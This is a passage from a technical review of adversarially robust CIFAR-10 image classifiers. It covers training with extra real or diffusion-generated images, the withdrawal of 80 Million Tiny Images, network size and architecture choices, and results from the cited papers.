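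The added images do little for ordinary training. Training on the same mixture without adversarial examples raised clean accuracy by only 0.4 points, to 96.4%, and left robust accuracy at 0%.

### Building the 500,000-image set

Carmon and colleagues took their images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32-by-32 pictures that other researchers had gathered by typing keywords into image search engines. CIFAR-10 is itself a hand-labelled subset of it. Most of the other pictures show none of the ten classes, and the keywords are unreliable, so the selection took several steps:

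1. They trained a WRN-28-10 to sort pictures into eleven classes, the ten of CIFAR-10 plus "none of these". For the eleventh class they used a million random pictures whose keywords did not occur in CIFAR-10.
2. They removed every picture that lay very close to a CIFAR-10 test image, so that the test set could not leak into training. This left 65.8 million candidates.
3. For each of the ten classes, they kept the 50,000 candidates that the sorting network assigned to it most confidently.
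4. A separate WRN-28-10, trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 alone, gave each picture its pseudo-label.
5. They trained the final WRN-28-10 with TRADES. Each batch held 128 CIFAR-10 images and 128 added ones, and the training attack was the usual ten-step PGD.

The resulting set has visible mistakes, and many of the images labelled "frog" or "deer" show neither animal. Carmon and colleagues estimate that 90 to 95% of the images are relevant. They left the errors in partly because real unlabelled data would also contain errors.

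The final network had 62.5% accuracy under the paper's strongest PGD attack. The same architecture trained with TRADES and early stopping, but without the added images, reached 54.1%.

### The size of the gain

Gowal and colleagues made the same comparison under stronger attacks. The table's first three rows give their results. The last row pairs two results from Rebuffi and colleagues, 60.07% using CutMix without added images and their RobustBench entry with added images.

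| Network and training | Robust, CIFAR-10 only (%) | Robust, with added images (%) | Robust gain (points) | Clean gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, plain | 50.80 | 58.41 | 7.61 | 6.08 |
| WRN-28-10, TRADES | 51.91 | 59.45 | 7.54 | 5.62 |
| WRN-70-16, TRADES, weight averaging | 57.20 | 65.88 | 8.68 | 5.81 |
| WRN-70-16, also CutMix | 60.07 | 66.58 | 6.51 | 4.98 |

Added images improve both clean and robust accuracy, whereas TRADES raises one by lowering the other. The first gain is about thirty times the standard deviation between runs, which is too large to be due to chance.

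The 8.68-point gain on the larger network includes the effects of two other changes. In the run with added images, Gowal and colleagues also changed the learning-rate schedule and drew seven of every ten images in a batch from the added set. In separate tests, the schedule change added 0.24 points and the new mixture added 0.95. Subtracting both leaves about 7.5 points, close to the gain on the smaller network, though the 0.95 was measured on a WRN-28-10 and may differ somewhat on the larger network.

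CutMix and extra images each help less when used together. CutMix added about 2.9 points of robust accuracy when training on CIFAR-10 alone but only 0.7 with the extra photographs, as one would expect if both help mainly by limiting robust overfitting.

### Quality, quantity and mixing ratio

How much the images help depends on which ones researchers pick. Gowal and colleagues used another classifier to rebuild the set in three sizes, then trained a WRN-28-10 on each with the plain loss.

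| Added images | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000, original set of Carmon and colleagues | 90.93 | 58.41 |
| 200,000, rebuilt | 90.95 | 57.29 |
| 500,000, rebuilt | 90.68 | 59.12 |
| 1 million, rebuilt | 91.00 | 58.89 |

Going from 200,000 to 500,000 images clearly helps, but going to 1 million lowers robust accuracy by 0.23 points, which is within the noise. Gowal and colleagues think the later images are less relevant, since the classifier picks its most confident candidates first. The rebuilt set beats the original by 0.71 points at the same size. The difference is similar for the WRN-70-16, which scores 65.87% with the rebuilt images and 65.06% with the original ones.

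Carmon and colleagues tested whether the relevance of their images mattered by replacing some or all of them with random pictures from the collection. On a small WRN-40-2, an entirely random set gave almost no gain, a half-relevant set gave a noticeable gain, and a set with about 80% relevant pictures did nearly as well as the full selection. In another test, 100,000 of their images gave about half the gain of 500,000. They warned against extrapolating from this because they had not tuned the training for each size.

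The mixing ratio determines how often the network sees each image. When CIFAR-10 and added images are mixed equally, each CIFAR-10 image appears ten times as often as each added one. At three CIFAR-10 images to seven added ones, the best ratio that Gowal and colleagues found, it appears about four times as often. The best run was also longer with added images, at the equivalent of 400 passes over CIFAR-10 instead of 200. At 800 passes, robust accuracy fell back to 56.98%, so training length still matters with 500,000 extra images.

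Uesato and colleagues got a much smaller gain from the same collection. Under the MultiTargeted attack, the published TRADES network scored 52.58%. Their own network of the same depth scored 53.35% with 200,000 added images and only 48.99% with 500,000. They blamed irrelevant images in the larger set, which is plausible given how they selected them. They first kept only images whose search keywords matched the CIFAR-10 classes, then ranked those by confidence. Carmon and colleagues counted only about 590,000 images in the whole collection with keywords that occur in CIFAR-10. If the two keyword lists were similar, a set of 500,000 included nearly all the matching images, so the ranking could filter out very few. This explanation is a guess, because other settings also differed between the two groups.

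Their best result, 56.30%, came from a 106-layer network, which they trained after noticing that smaller networks could not fit the enlarged training set. Most of their 3.72-point improvement over TRADES therefore came from depth, although the deeper network might have overfitted without the added images.

### Pre-training on ImageNet

In 2019, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika instead used extra images for pre-training. They trained a network adversarially on ImageNet, with its human labels, then continued training on CIFAR-10. Their WRN-28-10 has 54.92% robust and 87.11% clean accuracy on the leaderboard. Its robust accuracy is 4.61 points lower than that of the same-size network from Carmon and colleagues. The training recipes differ too much to judge pre-training itself, but half a million images resembling the test set seem to have helped more than a much larger set of less similar images.

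### Why the leaderboard marks extra data

Croce and colleagues wanted the leaderboard to show which training ideas work best, and a gain of seven or eight points from added images would hide the effects of most of them. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) lists the top five entries at the time with outside images and the top five without. Robust accuracy ranged from 53.74% to 57.14% without outside images and from 59.64% to 65.87% with them, so every listed entry that used them beat every one that didn't.

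However, the "extra data" column has the same tick for ImageNet pre-training as for 500,000 images from Tiny Images, and it doesn't show how carefully researchers selected the images.

### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

In the summer of 2020 the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images took it offline permanently. Research by Abeba Birhane, a PhD student in Dublin, prompted the withdrawal, according to Science Foundation Ireland's *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library* (2020). The dataset labelled thousands of pictures with slurs and contained pornographic photographs taken without consent, as VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reported. Its creators apologised and asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. They decided against cleaning it because it was too large, and its pictures too small, to check by hand, according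 to Gizmodo.

CIFAR-10 stayed in use, but the main source of matching extra images had been withdrawn. Gowal and colleagues still used pictures from it to train the 65.88% network they published that October. Anyone who wants to repeat these comparisons now needs a copy that the creators asked people to delete, and nobody can return to the source to select better images.

Progress with this source might have slowed anyway, because Carmon and colleagues had already found few relevant pictures in it beyond the first 500,000. Rebuffi and colleagues' 2021 network, with 66.58% robust accuracy, is still the best CIFAR-10 entry whose extra images were all real. All ten entries ranked above it trained on generated images or build on networks that did.

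## Training images made by generative models

After Tiny Images was withdrawn, researchers needed another source of extra images. In 2021 two groups trained robust classifiers on images from generative models, which are programs that learn to produce new images resembling their training set. The generative models had learned only from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 rose from 54.44% without generated images to 60.73% with the first million, and it reached 67.31% two years later.

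### From 50,000 photographs to millions of images

Most later work follows the procedure in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, which came from Gowal, Rebuffi and other researchers at DeepMind:

1. They took a generative model that had trained on the 50,000 photographs, and separately trained an ordinary classifier on the same photographs. The classifier was 95.68% accurate on the test set.
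2. They sampled images from the generator until each class had 100,000, using the ordinary classifier's answers as labels. For two weaker generators, they sampled five million images and kept the 100,000 per class on which the classifier was most confident.
3. They trained the robust classifier with TRADES, ten attack steps and weight averaging, on batches that mixed real and generated images in a fixed proportion.

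The training objective is a weighted sum of two adversarial losses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\Big[\max_{\delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\Big[\max_{\delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), \hat{y}\big)\Big]$$

Here α is the share of real images in a batch and ŷ is the label from the ordinary classifier.

The best generators so far are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to photographs and a network learns to remove it. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. The DeepMind team used an early diffusion model, DDPM (denoising diffusion probabilistic model). Wang, Pang and colleagues (*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, 2023) used a newer one, EDM (elucidating diffusion model), which needs only about 20 denoising steps.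 Their version takes the class as an input, so each image comes with its label and they needed the ordinary classifier only to filter the images.

An "epoch" here always means 50,000 images, whatever the mix of real and generated, so adding images doesn't by itself lengthen training. Wang and colleagues trained their best WRN-28-10 for 2,400 epochs, or 120 million images counting repeats. They used one real image for every four generated ones, which came from a pool of 20 million. Each real photograph appeared about 480 times and each generated image about five times.

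### How a generator can add anything

A generator trained only on the 50,000 photographs has no other source of information about cats or ships. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* also describes a widespread belief that generated images vary too little to train classifiers as accurate as those trained on the original photographs.

The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues also covers an algorithm that fits a generator first and a classifier second, which makes the result even more surprising. If the 50,000 photographs contained too little information to get past 54% robust accuracy, images from a generator fitted to them could not have helped. Adversarial training on the photographs alone therefore leaves some of their information unused.

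The DeepMind team argues that extra images must be varied and must not duplicate the training set. To check this, they took 10,000 images from each source and found each one's closest match among 10,000 training photographs, 10,000 test photographs and the other images from the same source. Ideal extra images would match each group about a third of the time. Of the MixUp images, 90% were closest to a training photograph and 4% to a test photograph. Of the DDPM images, 29% were closest to a training photograph, 29% to a test photograph and 42% to another generated image. MixUp therefore produces near-copies of training photographs, while DDPM produces new images that fall between the photographs.

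Even very crude images help a little. The team compressed the 5,000 photographs of each class to 200 numbers each, fitted a Gaussian distribution to each class, and sampled a million images. The samples were extremely blurry, but adding them raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 by 0.93 points when 80% of each batch was real. That gain is more than twice the standard deviation of 0.39 points across ten baseline networks. It is probably slightly too high because it is the best result from several mixing shares, but every share of real images from 50% to 90% gave some improvement.

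The paper's theory accounts for this. Imagine a classifier network large enough to fit any pattern. Training it on generated images is then enough for full robustness under three conditions:

- The labels are correct on all realistic images.
- The generator never produces an image that lies within the attack radius of a realistic one but gets a different label.
- Every region of realistic images has some chance of being sampled.

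The second condition prevents conflicting labels, so the network can bring its training loss to zero. Under the third condition, zero loss on the generated images implies zero loss on the realistic ones. A blurry Gaussian roughly meets these conditions. But unrealistic images take up some of a real network's limited capacity, so the generator should match the real images as closely as possible.

Two experiments in the same paper fit this account. In one, the team labelled the DDPM images with a classifier that was only 74.47% accurate. A WRN-28-10 trained on them still reached 58.15% robust accuracy, against 60.73% with more accurate labels. In the other, images from the generator BigGAN stood in for real images, and the training set was 99% Gaussian samples and 1% BigGAN images covering all ten classes. A WRN-70-16 scored 17.37 points higher than the much smaller ResNet-18, so a larger network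 does better with a poor generator as long as every class is represented.

A generator trained on more photographs can produce more useful training images. Tiny-ImageNet has 100,000 training images in 200 classes. Wang and colleagues trained an EDM on those images alone, and a million of its samples raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 21.56% to 23.40%. With samples from an EDM trained on the full ImageNet, of which Tiny-ImageNet is a subset, the same network reached 31.30%. The 31.30% result includes the effect of the additional ImageNet photographs, even though the classifier never trained on them directly.

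### Which generators help

The DeepMind team trained a WRN-28-10 with a million images from each of five sources, using the mix of real and generated images that worked best for each source. The network scored 54.44% without generated images. One of the sources, VDVAE, is a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress images and reconstruct them. Two others, BigGAN and StyleGAN2, are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones.

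| Source | FID (lower is better) | Closest match is another generated image (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fit | 117.62 | 99.65 | 55.37 |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 75.89 | 55.51 |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 70.22 | 55.99 |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 44.65 | 58.17 |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 41.54 | 60.73 |

Only images from StyleGAN2 and DDPM help much. StyleGAN2 has the better FID but gives 2.56 points less robust accuracy than DDPM. FID compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, so a generator that simply memorised the training set would get an almost perfect score and add nothing. The nearest-match test is designed to detect such memorisation, and it ranks the two generators correctly, although the team warns that the test's distance measure is crude.

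BigGAN images are convincing but too similar to one another. A WRN-28-10 trained on a growing number of BigGAN images and no real ones reached 43.34% on real test images, compared with 58.43% when trained on DDPM images. The BigGAN-trained network scored 51.61 points higher on unseen BigGAN images than on real photographs. For DDPM, the gap was 5.74 points.

### Distance between the real and generated distributions

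Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, reached similar results independently and gave a different account of them. They define a classifier's average robustness as the average distance from an image to the nearest point that the classifier gets wrong. They then prove that for any classifier h, real distribution D and generated distribution D̃ with the same mix of classes,

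$$\big|\,\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde{D}) - \mathrm{Rob}(h,D)\,\big| \;\le\; \mathrm{cwd}(D,\tilde{D})$$

The right-hand side is the conditional Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that can be achieved by pairing each generated image with a real one of the same class. By the triangle inequality, if two images of the same class are a distance d apart, their distances to the nearest misclassified point can differ by at most d. Averaging over all pairs gives the bound.

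The bound explains why a classifier that is robust on generated images should also be robust on real ones, but it is hard to use directly because it concerns an average distance, while leaderboards count the images still classified correctly under attacks within a fixed radius. The Wasserstein distance is also generally hard to estimate from samples. Sehwag and colleagues therefore proposed a substitute called ARC. They train a network to tell generated images from real ones while an attacker may alter both kinds by up to ε. With no attacker, even a four-layer network does this almost perfectly for every generator they tried. As ε grows, its accuracy falls towards 50%, the level of random guessing, and it falls faster when the generated images are close to the real ones. ARC is the area between the accuracy curve and the 50% line. They prove that the Wasserstein distance is at least four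 times ARC, so a large ARC shows that the two sets of images are far apart, but a small one doesn't prove that they are close.

For each of seven generators, Sehwag and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on a million generated images and no real photographs. Ranking the generators by ARC gave exactly the same order as ranking them by robust accuracy on real test images. Ranking them by FID gave a different order. For example, one BigGAN variant with an FID of 4.61 gave 32.4% robust accuracy, while a different GAN with a worse FID of 12.96 gave 43.5%. Images from DDPM gave 53.1%, more than the 48.7% from real photographs. Seven generators is a small sample, and the researchers who designed ARC also ran the test, but a perfect ranking of seven is unlikely to be luck.

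The two 2021 papers got different results with StyleGAN images. Sehwag and colleagues found that adding them to the training of a WRN-34-10 lowered robust accuracy from 53.1% to 52.5%, while adding DDPM images raised it to 60.6%. The DeepMind team gained 3.73 points with StyleGAN2 images. They tuned the mix of original and generated images separately for each generator and found that the best mix differs between generators, which may explain the different results.

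### Progress on one size of network

The networks in the table below are all the same size (WRN-28-10), so the changes come from the images and the training. All were trained with TRADES and weight averaging. The first three come from the DeepMind team and the last two from Wang and colleagues.

| Year | Generated images | Epochs | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | none | 400 | – | 54.44 |
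| 2021 | 1 million, DDPM | 400 | 85.97 | 60.73 |
| 2021 | 100 million, DDPM | 2,000 | 87.50 | 63.44 |
| 2023 | 1 million, EDM | 400 | 91.12 | 63.35 |
| 2023 | 20 million, EDM | 2,400 | 92.44 | 67.31 |

The first million DDPM images raised robust accuracy about as much as half a million real photographs had for the same network. Increasing the number to 100 million and training five times as long added 2.71 points. Replacing the million DDPM images with a million from a better generator, EDM, instead added 2.62 points with a small fraction of the computation. Using 20 times as many EDM images and training six times as long then added another 3.96 points.

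Better images account for only part of the 2.62-point gain. Wang and colleagues also used label smoothing, which they found added 0.52 points, picked the best million of five million images, and used a generator that takes the class as an input. They got 62.45% with an EDM that doesn't take the class, so about 0.9 points of the gain depend on the class input.

### More images or better images

Wang and colleagues varied the number of images and the length of training on the WRN-28-10. The table combines several of their experiments, and the batch size and the share of real images differ slightly between cells. In their tests, raising the batch size from 512 to 2,048 changed robust accuracy by up to about 0.6 points, so small differences in the table mean little.

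| EDM images | 400 epochs (%) | 800 epochs (%) | 1,600 epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 54.37 | 53.13 | – |
| 1 million | 63.35 | 63.96 | – |
| 5 million | 64.25 | 65.53 | 66.34 |
| 20 million | 64.27 | 65.66 | 67.14 |
| 50 million | 64.53 | – | 67.17 |

Without generated images, robust overfitting began at about epoch 90, so longer training did not help. The overfitting decreased as generated images were added and had essentially disappeared at 500,000 images. With that many or more, the last checkpoint was about as good as the best one.

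Once overfitting is gone, more images mainly make longer training worthwhile. At 400 epochs, going from one million to 50 million images raised robust accuracy by only 1.18 points. Wang and colleagues think the network is too small to use them all, but the short run also contributes, because the network processes only 14 million generated images in that time and most of the 50 million go unused. At 1,600 epochs, 20 million images beat five million by 0.80 points, but 50 million were no better than 20 million. Training for 2,400 epochs added only 0.17 points. This network seems to have nearly reached its limit, and further gains came with larger networks.

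To isolate the effect of image quality, Wang and colleagues kept the number of generated images at one million and varied how many denoising steps the EDM used. Too few steps produce poor images.

| Denoising steps | FID, with class input | Robust accuracy (%) | FID, without class input | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 57.78 | 37.78 | 57.19 |
| 10 | 2.48 | 62.81 | 2.64 | 61.92 |
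| 20 | 1.82 | 63.35 | 1.96 | 62.45 |
| 40 | 1.88 | 63.03 | 2.01 | 62.24 |

Within each column, lower FID goes with higher robust accuracy. Even the images generated in five steps gave accuracy more than three points higher than using no generated images. Each one-unit drop in FID also goes with a larger gain when FID is already low, about 0.8 points between 2.48 and 1.82, compared with about 0.15 points between 35.54 and 2.48. The differences between 15 and 40 steps are small, but the peak at 20 steps is probably real, because Wang and colleagues trained one of these settings five times and got a standard deviation of only 0.12 points.

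The ten-step images generated with class input have a worse FID than the 20-step images generated without it (2.48 against 1.96), yet they give higher robust accuracy (62.81% against 62.45%). This is probably because generating images of a requested class produces fewer labelling mistakes than classifying them afterwards. FID is therefore useful for comparing versions of one generator but unreliable for comparing different designs, as the GAN results also showed.

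Bartoldson and colleagues studied image quality on a much larger scale, with seven data sets of 30 or 100 million images. Five came from EDM, run with 5 steps (FID 35.54), 6 steps (14.26), 7 steps (6.79), 10 steps (2.48) and 20 steps (1.82). The sixth came from a related generator, PFGM++ (1.76), and the seventh from an EDM-type model with discriminator guidance (1.65). In discriminator guidance, a second network trained to tell real images from generated ones guides the denoising. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet on these sets, using almost every image only once.

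For a given amount of computation, better images gave a lower loss. With the worst images, most extra computation should go into a larger network, because networks overfit sooner to poor images and adding more of them helps less. With good images, extra computation should be split about equally between a larger network and more images. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted formulas to these runs that predict robustness from network size, number of images and FID.

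Generated images also make some older techniques redundant. Without added images, CutMix had raised robust accuracy by about three points. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) added CutMix to the training of a WRN-70-16 with a million DDPM images and gained only 0.62 points, from 63.58% to 64.20%. With a million EDM images, Wang and colleagues found CutMix 0.54 points worse than padding and cropping, and none of the four other augmentations they tried beat it either.

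### Training on generated images alone

A classifier may not need real photographs if the generated images are good enough. In 2021, a million DDPM images trained a better robust classifier than the 50,000 photographs did, and mixing the two worked better still. Wang and colleagues found the same for EDM images. With a million images, the best mixture was three real images to every seven generated ones. With five million, a ratio of two to eight was slightly better, by 0.05 to 0.20 points.

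Bartoldson and colleagues then trained a network on 300 million generated images, 100 million from each of their three best generators, and no real ones. Each image appeared only once during training. The network reached 71.7% robust accuracy and 93.27% clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16, trained on 50 million generated images mixed with real photographs, had reached 70.69% robust accuracy.

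The same group's record network, at 73.71%, trained on 500 million images drawn from the same pool of 300 million, with one real photograph for every seven generated images. It also trained for longer, so the two-point difference can't be attributed to the real photographs alone. The group added real photographs because they expected better data to help, which fits their FID results.

### Selecting images and reusing the generator

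By Wang and colleagues' timings, sampling 20 million images takes about 44 hours on four A100 graphics processors, and training a WRN-28-10 for 2,400 epochs takes about 138 hours on the same hardware. Generating the images therefore takes about a quarter of the total time. Wang and colleagues call it inefficient to need millions of images for a data set as small as CIFAR-10.

Choosing better images is a possible remedy, but there is little evidence for it in adversarial training. Sehwag and colleagues scored each generated image by how easily their attack-resistant discriminator recognised it as generated, and kept the least recognisable ones. This gained 0.2 to 0.5 points on average over random choice, depending on the type of attack.

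Results from ordinary training are more encouraging. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?*, generated variants of only the roughly 30 to 40% of training images that a network fails to learn early on. This worked better than generating variants of every image, and it improved accuracy by up to 2.8% across several data sets and network types. The result may not carry over to adversarial training, where almost every image is hard to learn.

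Huang and colleagues instead take more from the generator than its images. To remove noise, a diffusion model has to build internal features that describe what is in a picture. They tested how useful these features are by training a single linear layer on top of a frozen diffusion model. The result resisted small changes better than an ordinary classifier did, but it was well short of an adversarially trained one. They therefore use the features as a guide during adversarial training:

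$$L = L_{\text{adv}} - \lambda\,\mathrm{sim}\big(g(h(\hat{x})),\, h_{\text{diff}}(x_t)\big)$$

Here h(x̂) are the classifier's internal features on the attacked image, and h_diff(x_t) are the frozen diffusion model's features on a slightly noisy copy of the original. The function g is a small trainable network that maps between the two, sim is cosine similarity, and λ sets the weight of the term. The term trains the classifier to represent the attacked image much as the diffusion model represents the original.

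On CIFAR-10 they applied the method on top of one million, 20 million and 50 million EDM images, using the same EDM that generated them. They report gains in both clean and robust accuracy across these settings, and on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. If the gain holds with 50 million images, the features must give the classifier something the images alone don't. The method needs the diffusion model only during training, so the finished classifier runs as fast as before.

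## Larger networks and better architectures

Adding more generated images eventually stopped improving the WRN-28-10, but the WRN-70-16, which has about seven times as many parameters, passed 70% robust accuracy when trained on the same kind of images. Part of the rise in record accuracy therefore comes from larger networks. Better architectures of the same size account for a smaller part, and their contribution shrinks as training images become plentiful.

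### Why attacked images are harder to fit

Mądry and colleagues argued in 2017 that a network needs far more capacity to resist attacks than to classify clean images. For example, a straight line might separate two classes of points on a plane. If an attacker can move each point anywhere within a small square around it, a robust classifier has to keep each whole square on the correct side. The straight line may cut through some of the squares, in which case the boundary has to wind between them, and that requires a larger network.

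They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a standard residual network and a version ten times wider.

| Training | Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | standard | 92.7 | 0.8 | 0.00357 |
| Ordinary | ten times wider | 95.2 | 3.5 | 0.00371 |
| PGD | standard | 79.4 | 43.7 | 1.11 |
| PGD | ten times wider | 87.3 | 45.8 | 0.0218 |

The standard network fits unmodified training images as well as the wide one does. On attacked images, its loss stays at 1.11, so it typically gives the correct class a probability of about 33%, compared with about 98% for the wide network. In a parallel experiment on MNIST, the smallest networks learned to classify digits under ordinary training, but under PGD training they assigned every image the same class.

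The wide network's training loss is about fifty times lower, but its robust test accuracy is only 2.1 points higher. Mądry and colleagues did not stop training early, so robust overfitting probably hid much of the benefit of the extra capacity.

### Size with the training images held fixed

In a 2020 study, Gowal and colleagues used plain PGD training on twelve WideResNets that differed only in depth and width. They trained each network once on CIFAR-10 alone and once with 500,000 added photographs. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

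| Depth | Width 10 | Width 15 | Width 20 | Width 10, added images | Width 15, added images | Width 20, added images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 50.80 | 51.79 | 51.78 | 58.41 | 59.81 | 59.90 |
| 34 | 51.18 | 51.12 | 52.91 | 58.52 | 59.61 | 60.90 |
| 40 | 51.89 | 52.18 | 53.19 | 59.47 | 60.44 | 60.97 |
| 46 | 52.02 | 52.74 | 53.24 | 59.40 | 60.56 | 61.14 |

A WideResNet's parameter count grows in proportion to its depth and the square of its width, so the largest network here has about seven times as many parameters as the smallest. It scores 2.44 points higher than the smallest without added images and 2.73 higher with them. At depth 28, increasing the width from 15 to 20 gains nothing without added images and 0.09 points with them. The WRN-46-15 has about as many parameters as the WRN-28-20 and takes about as long to train, but scores 0.96 points higher without added images and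 0.66 higher with them. Repeated runs of the smallest network had a standard deviation of about 0.25 points, so single steps in the table mean little, but the overall trend is clear.

Several teams have trained both the WRN-28-10 and the WRN-70-16 on the same images. The parameter count doubles 2.9 times from the smaller network to the larger, and the last column gives the gain in robust accuracy per doubling.

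| Training images | WRN-28-10 (%) | WRN-70-16 (%) | Gain (points) | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (Huang, Lu and colleagues) | 51.66 | 52.80 | 1.14 | 0.4 |
| plus real photographs (Gowal and colleagues) | 62.80 | 65.88 | 3.08 | 1.1 |
| plus 1 million generated (Rebuffi and colleagues) | 60.75 | 64.25 | 3.50 | 1.2 |
| plus 100 million generated (*Improving Robustness using Generated Data*) | 63.44 | 66.11 | 2.67 | 0.9 |

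The larger network gains about three points of robust accuracy with added images but little without them. The gain doesn't keep growing with the number of images. Rows differ in training length and augmentation, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

A much smaller network, the ResNet-18, scores 56.66% with one million generated images and 58.63% with 100 million, in both cases more than four points below the WRN-28-10. At these sizes, using a bigger network raised accuracy more than using 100 times as many images. The WRN-28-10 with 100 million images (63.44%) trails the WRN-70-16 with one million (64.25%), even though it also trained for longer.

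The returns shrink beyond that. Rebuffi and colleagues also trained a WRN-106-16, which has about 1.5 times the parameters of the WRN-70-16, on the million images. It reached 64.64% robust accuracy, a gain of 0.39 points, or about 0.6 points per doubling of parameters. Its clean accuracy did not improve (88.50% against 88.54%).

Larger networks still raised robust accuracy when Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million higher-quality images. On RobustBench, their WRN-82-8 scores 71.59% and their WRN-94-16, with between four and five times the parameters, scores 73.71%. That is about one point per doubling of parameters, although the leaderboard does not show whether the two networks trained for equally long. The WRN-82-8 has under a third of the parameters of the WRN-70-16 but scores higher than every WRN-70-16 on the list, so the best network size is hard to judge separately from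 the training images.

### The dispute over width

Most teams used wide networks because of the 2017 result. Boxi Wu, Jinghui Chen and colleagues questioned this in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020). They measured the share of images for which no allowed change alters the network's answer, whether or not it is right, and called this perturbation stability.

The networks had depth 34 and were trained with TRADES, whose weight β (λ in the paper) sets how strongly training penalises a change in the prediction when the input is perturbed. Researchers had usually tuned this weight on a small network and reused the value, 6, on larger ones. The accuracies below are averages over three runs under a 20-step PGD attack.

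| Width | Clean, weight 6 (%) | Stability, weight 6 (%) | Robust, weight 6 (%) | Best weight | Clean, best weight (%) | Robust, best weight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.26 | 69.33 | 47.81 | 9 | 73.78 | 48.01 |
| 5 | 84.44 | 68.27 | 54.45 | 12 | 81.59 | 55.61 |
| 10 | 84.90 | 67.25 | 54.18 | 18 | 82.21 | 56.43 |

With the regularization weight fixed at 6, wider networks are more accurate but less stable, and doubling the width from 5 to 10 slightly lowers robust accuracy. When the weight is tuned separately for each width, the widest network is also the most robust, so the disagreement was mostly due to tuning.

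Stronger attacks weaken the original complaint further. At weight 6, the width-5 network beats the width-10 network only under PGD. Under FAB, one of AutoAttack's four attacks, the wider network leads by 52.68% to 52.13%, and it also leads under the other two attacks that Boxi Wu and colleagues tried. Raising the weight still helps, bringing the width-10 network to 54.06% under FAB. But it also lowers clean accuracy by 2.69 points, so part of the gain comes from trading clean accuracy for robust accuracy.

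Their theoretical explanation is less convincing. If the loss has a gradient of size at most L near an image, an attacker with allowance ε can raise it by at most εL. For a simple fully connected network of width m and depth H, whose weights stay close to their random starting values, they prove that

$$L = O\big(\sqrt{mH}\big)$$

This is only an upper bound, so it doesn't show that wide networks actually have large gradients. Depth enters the formula in the same way as width, but in experiments by Gowal and colleagues, adding depth raised robust accuracy more than adding width for the same number of parameters. Direct measurements are better evidence, and in these, wider networks did have larger gradients during training.

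Trying six weights for the stability term on a WRN-34-10 took 192 GPU hours. Boxi Wu and colleagues cut this to 50 with width adjusted regularisation. They tune the weight on a very thin network, record the ratio between the clean loss and the stability term at the end of training, and then automatically adjust the weight on a larger network to keep that ratio. On the WRN-34-10, the weight settled at 16.43 and the network reached 56.46% accuracy under PGD, as good as the manual search. With added real images, widening the network from WRN-28-10 to WRN-28-20 raised the method's accuracy under AutoAttack from 60.02% to 61.84%.

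The advice to use large weights may apply mainly when training images are scarce. With generated images, Wang and colleagues got their best WideResNet results at a weight of 5.

### Smooth activation functions

Between its layers, a network applies a simple function to every internal value. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones alone, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. SiLU, also known as Swish, has no such jump:

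$$\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Adversarial training uses gradients with respect to both the image and the weights. Earlier work on ImageNet had suggested that smooth activation functions let training find harder attacks and compute better weight updates.

On CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues replaced ReLU with SiLU in a WRN-28-10, which raised robust accuracy from 50.80% to 51.40% without added images and from 58.41% to 59.54% with them. The gains are about 2.5 and 4.5 times the standard deviation between runs, so the second is very unlikely to be luck. Softplus, another smooth function, did worse than ReLU in both settings, so smoothness alone does not explain the gains. GELU, also smooth, helped only with added images. SiLU was one of the changes in the team's 2020 record.

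Huang, Lu and colleagues found that the benefit of smooth activation functions depends on the rest of the training recipe. They tuned weight decay separately for each activation function and compared the functions across network sizes and three datasets. Under a basic recipe, the smooth functions usually did not beat ReLU, but under a more elaborate one, SiLU did beat it. Smooth functions also needed weight decay switched off for the scaling parameters in the batch-normalisation layers. The team kept ReLU in its own design.

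### Blocks, stages and architecture search

A WideResNet passes the image through three stages, each a chain of similar blocks. The standard version gives every stage the same number of blocks and the same width multiplier. Huang, Lu and colleagues trained more than 1,200 networks and found that an uneven arrangement is more robust. The most robust networks had about half as many blocks in the last stage as in each of the first two, and roughly half the width multiplier. For a fixed amount of computation, robust accuracy rose as they made the networks deeper and narrower, peaked when blocks made up about 70% of the combined total of blocks and width multipliers, and then fell quickly.

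They also rebuilt the block itself. The figures below are for a network with the depth and width of the WRN-70-16, under CW, a 40-step attack on the gap between the correct class's logit and the best wrong one:

- The standard block, with two convolutions, gives 54.52%.
- A "bottleneck" block, which narrows the data before the main convolution and widens it again afterwards, gives 55.07%.
- Splitting that convolution into four parallel groups gives 55.53%.
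- Chaining smaller convolutions inside the block, so that each one builds on the last, gives 56.94%.
- A module that rescales whole channels according to their overall activity, known as squeeze-and-excitation, brings the total to 57.78%.

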